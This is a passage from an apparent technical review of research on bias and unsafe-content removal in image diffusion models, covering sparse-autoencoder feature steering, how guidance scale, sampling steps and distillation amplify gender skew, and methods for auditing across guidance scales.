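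Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, chose individual features inside the denoising network. They trained an autoencoder on the output of cross-attention blocks at all denoising steps and scored each feature $i$ for a concept:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(\text{with})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{with})}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{without})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{without})}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength in images with or without the concept. A feature that is active in every image scores close to zero. Only a small fraction of features scored high, which suggests that the autoencoder learned a few features for each concept.

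Cywiński and Deja tested the method by removing artistic styles and everyday objects from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They multiplied the selected features by a negative number, which pushes the activations past zero, so the results don't show what happens when a feature is absent. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that training without labels can spread one concept over several features, so switching off the best-matching feature may leave part of the concept behind. It addresses this by using labels during training. *PEAK* (2026) uses sparse features to guide permanent changes to a model's weights.

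### Sparse features in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5

Autoencoders designed for language models don't work well on FLUX without adjustments. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained them on FLUX.1 Schnell in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), and more than 99% of the features never became active. A few directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations, and the autoencoder used its features to represent those. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of inactive features to below 30%.

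The sparse features were easier for a vision-language model to describe than single neurons. Adding a feature often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt suited it. For example, adding a feature for anime style changed images generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person". A gender feature that has no effect with one prompt could therefore still affect the images generated from another.

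In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for unsafe features in FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They trained autoencoders on the differences in activations between harmful prompts and minimally rewritten safe versions. During generation, their SafeDIG method moves activations toward the reconstructed safe pattern or away from features associated with harm.

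On I2P, with ten images per prompt, the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged fell from 24.7% to 11.5% in FLUX and from 45.7% to 25.7% in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Some of the remaining flags are probably false positives from Q16. The team adapted SAeUron to FLUX, where it reduced the rate only to 21.0%.

Xue and colleagues conclude that the best place to intervene is the middle of the transformer, where text and image information mix. The table shows the share of FLUX images flagged for different intervention positions. For the last column, the team trained the autoencoder on other kinds of harm, then adapted the decoder to sexual content.

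| Position | Original decoder | Adapted decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 19.7% | 20.5% |
| Middle blocks | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Late blocks | 21.8% | 24.4% |

The middle blocks do slightly better than the text encoder after adaptation, but much worse before it. This ranking depends on how the team prepared the autoencoder, so it is weak evidence about where FLUX represents harm. The team notes that it didn't trace the effect to particular attention layers or denoising steps, and that the difference between paired prompts may reflect more than safety.

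### Drawing a woman and choosing to draw one

A model can have a feature for female doctors that is rarely active. In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such features in several models, including SDXL and FLUX.1 Schnell. They scored each feature by $d(1-\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the share of images in which it is active and $d$ is how different those images are from the average. A high score means the feature is rare and distinctive.

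With prompts for a doctor, the search found a feature for female doctors in SDXL and one for female doctors with curly or afro-textured hair in FLUX. More of the high-scoring features were hard to interpret in FLUX than in SDXL. The team also showed 25 people sets of ten images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked them to look for rare attributes that the search had found. On average, participants saw each attribute in 1.2 of ten images of doctors and 0.7 of ten images of CEOs.

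The model therefore has the feature, and an explanation of why these images are scarce has to cover why the feature is so seldom active. *RAIGen* measured feature activity at the last denoising step, when the picture is nearly finished, so its measurements can't explain this. At that step, a feature for female doctors is rarely active because few of the pictures show women.

The hair and moustache features in DiffLens raise the same problem. Suppose the starting noise and the prompt lead the network toward a woman in the early steps, and a feature for long hair then produces her hair. Switching that feature off would give her short hair but wouldn't affect what led the network toward a woman. A classifier that relies on hair might still label her as a man, so the measured gender split would change even though the early steps had not.

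To tell these cases apart, researchers could switch off the hair feature at different steps and check the face, body and clothes as well as the hair. If only the hair changed, the feature would control only the hair's appearance. If the whole person changed, but only when the feature was switched off early, it would be part of the process that determines perceived gender. DiffLens applies the same scaling at every step, so its results can't distinguish the two cases.

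Part of the cause could also lie in information that the autoencoder loses. With 32 active features per vector, DiffLens balanced gender slightly better than with 128, but reconstructed P2's images less accurately. In Stable Diffusion, the reconstruction sometimes changed the background. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, mentions work on whether sparse autoencoders merge several concepts into one feature or miss expected features. If the autoencoder missed some of the information that makes the model generate more men, DiffLens would leave that information in the activations, and the list of bias features wouldn't include it.

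## How guidance and sampling settings change the result

The directions and features that researchers find in a denoising network describe one fixed set of weights, but the same weights can produce different mixes of people depending on the settings used to generate the images. The user chooses the number of denoising steps and the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the sampler pushes each image toward the prompt. Some samplers also add fresh random noise during denoising. Researchers can change one setting and keep everything else the same, so they can be confident that the setting caused any change in the mix.

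### Why guidance can enlarge a majority

At each step, the sampler combines the network's prediction for the prompt $y$ with its prediction for the null prompt $\varnothing$, which is usually an empty text:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z,\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon(z,y)-\epsilon(z,\varnothing)\big)$$

If the guidance scale $w$ is 0, the sampler ignores the prompt. If it is 1, the sampler uses the model's prediction for the prompt unchanged, which means no guidance. Above 1, the sampler goes beyond that prediction, further from the model's prediction for the null prompt. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for the FLUX.2 model that appears below.

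Guidance is meant to produce images with the probabilities

$$p_w(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p(x\mid\varnothing)\left(\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid\varnothing)}\right)^{w}$$

The fraction is how much more likely an image is with the prompt than without it. Suppose guidance depends only on the group, so the fraction has one value for all images of women and another for all images of men. Adding up the images in each group then gives a rule for the odds of a woman, meaning the share of women divided by the share of men:

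$$\text{odds}_w=(\text{odds with the null prompt})^{1-w}\times(\text{odds with the prompt})^{w}$$

If the null prompt gives an even mix of women and men, its odds are 1 and don't affect the result. An occupation with 30% women has odds of 30/70, or 0.43. At $w=3$ the odds are 0.43 cubed, about 0.079, which means 7.3% women.

If the null prompt produces 60% women, its odds of showing a woman are 1.5. At $w=3$, this multiplies the final odds of a woman by $1.5^{-2}$, or about 0.44, compared with a balanced null prompt. A job that is 70% male without guidance then becomes 96.6% male, while a job that is 70% female becomes only 85.0% female. A job that is 55% female becomes about 45% female.

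Guidance therefore increases the share of whatever is more common with the prompt than with the null prompt, which isn't always the majority. The same would apply to unsafe content. As a hypothetical example, if nudity appeared in 1% of images for the null prompt and 5% for some harmless prompt, the formula would give 59% at $w=3$. However, the experiments that test guidance scales most directly have measured gender, not unsafe content.

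### Why the formula is only approximate

In practice, guidance also responds to pose, lighting and anything else the prompt affects, so the fraction varies within each group. The sampler also doesn't produce the intended distribution. It combines the two predictions separately at every noise level, and the combined predictions don't match what adding noise to any one set of images would give. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves this mismatch between the sampler's output and the intended distribution for simple mixtures. Stronger guidance draws more samples from the edge of the range that fits the prompt. If the network's predictions contain any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples outside that range, which would explain why very high guidance scales distort pictures.

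Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later derived exact results for a case with several groups in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They model the images for a prompt as several bell curves of equal width, and those for the null prompt as a single curve of the same width in the middle. In this model, guidance exaggerates the features that set each group apart and concentrates the images around the one that the sampler would make from a starting grid of zeros. The team found both effects in large pretrained image models, although the concentration was limited.

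Their theorem also shows how inaccurate the odds formula can be. For two well-separated groups on a single axis, split 70–30, with a null prediction halfway between them, the theorem gives a split of about 82–18 at a scale of 3, while the odds formula gives 93–7. Guidance still enlarges the majority, but by much less than the odds formula predicts.

### Model bias and guidance bias

In *Stay Fair!*, the paper that defines bias as a group's share in the output minus its share in a target, Kim and colleagues split this gap into two parts:

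$$\text{Bias}^{w}=\underbrace{Q^{w}-Q^{\text{ref}}}_{\text{guidance bias}}+\underbrace{Q^{\text{ref}}-T}_{\text{model bias}}$$

$Q^w$ is the group's share at scale $w$, $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is its share at a reference scale, and $T$ is its target share. For an ordinary model, the reference scale is 1, which means no guidance. If men make up 70% of a model's images of doctors without guidance and 90% at its default scale, and the target is 50%, then the share is 20 points above the target without guidance, and guidance adds another 20.

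Guidance at scale $w$ multiplies a noisy image's probability by $f^w$, where $f$ measures how well the image fits the prompt. Kim and colleagues prove that the intended distribution keeps its group ratio at every scale if the values of $f$ are distributed identically in all groups at every noise level. Equal averages aren't enough. Suppose $f$ is always 2 for images of women, and either 1 or 3 with equal probability for images of men. Both averages are 2, but at $w=3$ images of women get a weight of 8 and images of men an average weight of 14, which turns an even split into 64% men. For the images a sampler actually makes, the proof covers only an idealized Gaussian case.

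In the odds formula, the scale has no effect when the null prompt gives the same mix as the prompt, because the two odds are then equal. StayFair, the team's method, therefore shifts the null prompt's text vector for each prompt along the difference between "male" and "female" until the share of women is about the same at the lowest and highest scales. Guidance pushes away from the null prompt, so moving the null prompt toward men weakens a push toward men.

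The team tested 33 occupations at five scales, with 300 images per occupation at each scale. The last column gives the distance from an even split at the worst scale, averaged over occupations.

| Model | Scales | Points from an even split, usual guidance → StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 32.5 → 30.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 43.0 → 36.6 |
| FLUX.2 (9 billion parameters) | 1 to 5 | 44.3 → 36.0 |

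In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points across guidance scales. StayFair reduced this to 8.4 points with almost no change in image quality. But the remaining split was 86–14, which is 36 points from even, so guidance accounts for the smaller part of the skew in FLUX.2.

The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 also show how much the odds formula overstates the skew. If the null prompt produces an even split, the formula would turn a 55–45 split into roughly 92–8 at a scale of 12.5. The average occupation in the test reached about 82–18 at its worst scale, even though many occupations probably start with a skew much larger than 55–45.

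StayFair chooses its shift by looking at the output, so its success is evidence that the bias can be controlled. A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence that guidance contributes to the bias. The team trained a model on handwritten digits, with each digit standing for an occupation and its color, red or green, standing for gender. The share of red ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. Without guidance, the model's shares were within about 2 percentage points of the training data, and the gap grew with the guidance scale. About two-thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest scales.

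The team then used an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the image. With the same diffusion model, the digits drifted in opposite directions depending on whether the classifier was trained on the original or the reversed colors. The direction of the drift therefore came from the guidance, not from the majority in the model.

### A null prompt that seems to lean toward women

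Kim and colleagues also asked why image generators exaggerate male majorities more than female ones. They used four prompts for each of 25 occupations with published US workforce figures, and compared the share of women at low and high guidance scales.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male-majority cases in which guidance enlarged the majority | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Female-majority cases in which it did | 70.8% | 39.6% |
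| Average growth of the male majorities that grew | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average growth of the female majorities that grew | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Share of women at which guidance has no effect | 61% | 63% |
| The same, after a shift of the null prompt toward men | 52% | 50% |

For FLUX.2, the first row comes to 50 of 52 cases and the second to 19 of 48. The contrast is harder to interpret because "majority" refers to the workforce, not to the model's images. Photographers count as a female-majority occupation because women hold 50.7% of the jobs. If FLUX.2 draws mostly male photographers without guidance and an even larger share of men with it, guidance has increased the model's own majority, but the table records this as a female majority that didn't grow.

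The last two rows avoid this problem because they depend only on the model's images. In FLUX.2, raising the guidance scale tended to reduce the share of women in occupations that had less than about 63% women at the low scale, and to increase it in occupations above that point. In the odds formula, this turning point is the share of women that the null prompt gives, so Kim and colleagues infer that the null prompt leans toward women in both models. This is surprising, because web images usually show more men. They suggest that an effort to rebalance the training data may have caused the lean, though neither model's data is public. If so, the effort has made male majorities larger at the scales people normally use.

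Shifting the null prompt toward men moved the turning point close to 50% and reduced the difference between male and female amplification from 3.8 points to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2. The null prompt can therefore control this asymmetry, though something else probably contributes in FLUX.2.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the original null prompt leaned toward women, because shifting the prompt toward men should lower the turning point whatever its original balance. The turning point is also inexact, since it was 45% in the digit experiment even though the training set was half red overall. Counting the men and women in images the models generate from the null prompt would be a more direct check.

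Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a noisier pattern, with a turning point below 50% women. This bears on a finding by Girrbach and colleagues that a moderate skew in the LAION data often became an extreme one in early Stable Diffusion models. Guidance could amplify the skew in this way, producing an S-shaped curve, because the odds formula raises the odds to a power. But those models also drew mostly men for many words that accompany women in the data. Guidance doesn't seem to explain that part, because a null prompt that leans toward men would make it push the images toward women.

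Raising the guidance scale doesn't always enlarge the largest racial group either. In Stable Diffusion 3, it enlarged that group for "author" but shrank it for "singer" and "scientist", and two groups grew at once for "photographer". Shifting the null prompt reduced the average variation across scales from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

### The number of steps and the added noise

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied several sampling settings without changing the models. They used two image datasets and Stable Diffusion 2.1. One dataset contains handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, and the other contains faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. In each case, they measured the share of generated images that followed the stereotyped pairing, such as an old person shown as a man.

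They number the guidance scale differently, as some other papers do. They write the guided prediction as $(1+w)$ times the prompt's prediction minus $w$ times the null prompt's, so a scale of 0 means no guidance and corresponds to 1 in the formula above. A reported scale of 3 may therefore be 3 or 4 in that formula, depending on the paper's numbering.

In both the digits and the faces, the stereotyped share rose with guidance. It was below the share in the training data at low guidance scales with few sampling steps, and above it at high scales. The size of the difference is uncertain for the faces, because the paper gives their training skew as 95% in the text and 99.5% in some of its figures. The original version of the dataset has a 99.5% skew, and the team may have used more than one version. If a model produced the stereotyped pairing 97% of the time, that would be amplification if the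 training skew was 95%, but reduction if it was 99.5%.

In a test with digits in ten colors, guidance again worked against the majority. Each digit had its own color in 90% of its training images, and the color for 9 was grey. At a very high guidance scale, the model stopped drawing grey 9s. Grey is in the middle of the color range, close to the average that the null prediction represents, so guidance pushes images away from it. Roos and colleagues avoided this problem in their main guidance test by using only red and green.

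In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men in images for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of sampling steps increased from 6 to 250. The share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, roughly a quarter of what it had been. Chance is an unlikely explanation because each setting had more than 600 labelled images. Poor image quality at few steps could have affected the labels, but the share of men kept rising after a quality score had levelled off.

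The sampler for the ten-color digits starts at a noise level of 80 and works down toward 0. Adding fresh noise made almost no difference above 40 or below 5, but between those levels, more noise produced more images with the stereotyped color. This fits the sample runs, where the final color of most digits became recognizable at a level of about 15. The color is probably still unsettled above 40 and already fixed below 5. Larger models similarly form broad features before fine ones, but the team tested this range of noise levels only on colored digits.

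### An explanation that nobody has tested

Roos and colleagues suggest that most paths from noise to image lead to the stereotyped result, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than on any other. More steps with added noise would give more chances to jump.

The argument leaves out how many runs can jump in each direction. Suppose 90 of 100 runs are heading for the stereotyped result. If 5% of them jump away and 45% of the other ten jump toward it, 4.5 runs move each way and the mix stays at 90–10. The two flows balance even though each of the ten is nine times as likely to jump as each of the 90. In theory, a sampler with exact predictions and small enough steps gives the same mix with or without added noise, a standard result that Pfrommer and colleagues restate. The jumps can therefore explain amplification only if errors in the network or the sampler upset this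 balance.

The explanation also doesn't fit the images of lawyers. In the small models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise. In Stable Diffusion, it mattered even though the sampler added none, so the number of jumps can't explain the effect. The team suggests instead that with few steps, large early errors may push the image off its usual path, and later steps may then lead it to a rarer result. That would fit the higher share of women at few steps, but the team hasn't tested it. One test would be to take large steps only at the start of a run, then only at the end, and compare the shares of women.

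### Exaggerating a skew on purpose

Some researchers want biased images. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, use them to repair image classifiers that have learned a shortcut. In one of their datasets, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. The method has three steps:

1. A diffusion model trains on the skewed photographs and generates new ones for each class with guidance.
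2. A classifier trains only on the generated images and learns the shortcut thoroughly.
3. The team runs this classifier on the real photographs. Its mistakes reveal those that break the pattern, such as a waterbird over land, and a final classifier gives them more weight.

The final classifier was right about 91% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 63% for a classifier trained the ordinary way. The generated images therefore preserved the shortcut well enough to be useful.

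The method provides less evidence that guidance exaggerates a skew. With no guidance, accuracy on the hardest group was still about 88%. It peaked at a scale of 2 in the formula above (1 in the paper's numbering) and was slightly lower at higher scales. The training set is so skewed that a model that only copies it already produces the shortcut in nearly every image. The team also measured classifier accuracy, not how often each background appeared at each scale.

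### Fast models behave differently from slow ones with few steps

Most fast generators are separate models that developers have trained to imitate a slower one, a process called distillation. This training can change the mix in either direction, so the lawyer experiment doesn't show that fast generators are less biased, even though they use only a few steps.

*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast models with the slower models they replace. It used prompts that leave the color open, such as "a photo of a car", and generated 64 images per prompt with each model. It then measured how much of the color distribution had moved, after subtracting an estimate of the difference chance would produce. The result ranged from about 5% for LCM to 30% for a version of NitroFusion, both fast versions of SDXL. Two other fast versions of SDXL, Turbo and DMD2, produced fewer grey objects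 and more warm-colored ones. Compared with its slower original, FLUX.1 Schnell changed in the opposite direction.

The shift in DMD2 looked much like the effect of raising the slower model's guidance scale from 5 to about 15. Distillation can therefore leave a model with something like strong guidance built in, even when its own guidance setting is zero. The comparison is a correlation between two color patterns, and Turbo's shift matched the effect of guidance much less closely. In a smaller check of perceived gender, the skew grew in Turbo, barely changed in LCM and Lightning, and shrank slightly in an LCM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

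### Auditing across guidance scales

Researchers usually measure bias at one guidance scale, and a model that passes there may fail at another. Kim and colleagues tested a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that others had fine-tuned for gender balance, using 7.5 as the reference scale. Between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 19.3 points. StayFair reduced this variation to 9.4 points. Fair Diffusion, which assigns each image a gender and steers toward it, worked less well at high scales, where the push toward the prompt outweighed the one toward the assigned gender.

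Checking every guidance scale requires generating many images, so Rahman and colleagues trained a small network to predict the outcome. For each of three prompts, they ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,000 starting grids at six scales and recorded CLIP's masculinity score at every step. The network learned to continue a series of these scores to the final step. On eight scales that weren't in its training data, up to 20, its final scores matched the real ones to within sampling error in 18 of 24 cases. Each run took 0.26 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for Stable Diffusion.

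The audit measures how far the average score is from an even 0.5 at each scale, and counts a violation if the largest distance is clearly above 0.10. The table gives the team's reported intervals.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47 (violation) | 0.16 to 0.26 (violation) |
| Librarian | 0.41 to 0.51 (violation) | 0.34 to 0.44 (violation) |
| Scientist | 0.07 to 0.17 (inconclusive) | 0.04 to 0.14 (inconclusive) |

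The intervals are too narrow because they cover only the chance variation among the small network's predictions. They extend 0.05 either side of the estimate, but the mismatch between predicted and real scores reached 0.09 for the scientist prompt at a scale of 20. An error of that size doesn't change the verdicts for lawyers and librarians without StayFair, but it could change the verdict in a close case. The score also averages CLIP's probabilities instead of counting people, so 0.5 could describe an even mix or a set of people who each receive a probability near 0.5.

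The savings depend on reusing the small network, so an auditor who needs only one answer for one prompt gains little. Collecting the runs to train and check the network took 7,600 full generations per prompt for the standard model, while directly generating 1,000 images at each of the eight scales would take 8,000.

### Which setting shows what the model learned?

If the same weights give 5% or 1% female lawyers depending on the number of sampling steps, it isn't obvious which figure describes the model. Roos and colleagues argue for using the figure from a very large number of steps, because it follows the learned denoising equation most exactly.

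That answer also needs a guidance scale of 1. With guidance on, taking more steps only makes the sampler follow the guided equation more closely, and the network was never trained to match that equation. At a scale of 1 with many small steps, the sampler follows the predictions the network was trained to make. In Kim and colleagues' results, the share of each digit generated at that setting came within 2 points of its share in the training data, which supports this choice. Running the sampler with and without added noise would be a further check, since the results should agree if the network's predictions are accurate.

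Few studies of text-to-image models can turn guidance off, because the images often look poor and classifiers may mislabel the people in them. Kim and colleagues left out the lowest scales for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 because of image quality. If guidance has most of its effect at low scales in those models, as it did with the digits, comparisons that start at a scale of 2.5 miss much of that effect and count it as part of the model's own bias.

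The same problem affects comparisons between training data and output. Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion at a single guidance scale, so the exaggeration that remained after they matched captions to prompts could come from the network, guidance or both. The face models of Hakemi and colleagues take no prompt, so guidance can't explain their skew. Default settings are the right choice for studying what people see when they use a product, even though the resulting mix may differ from what the network learned.
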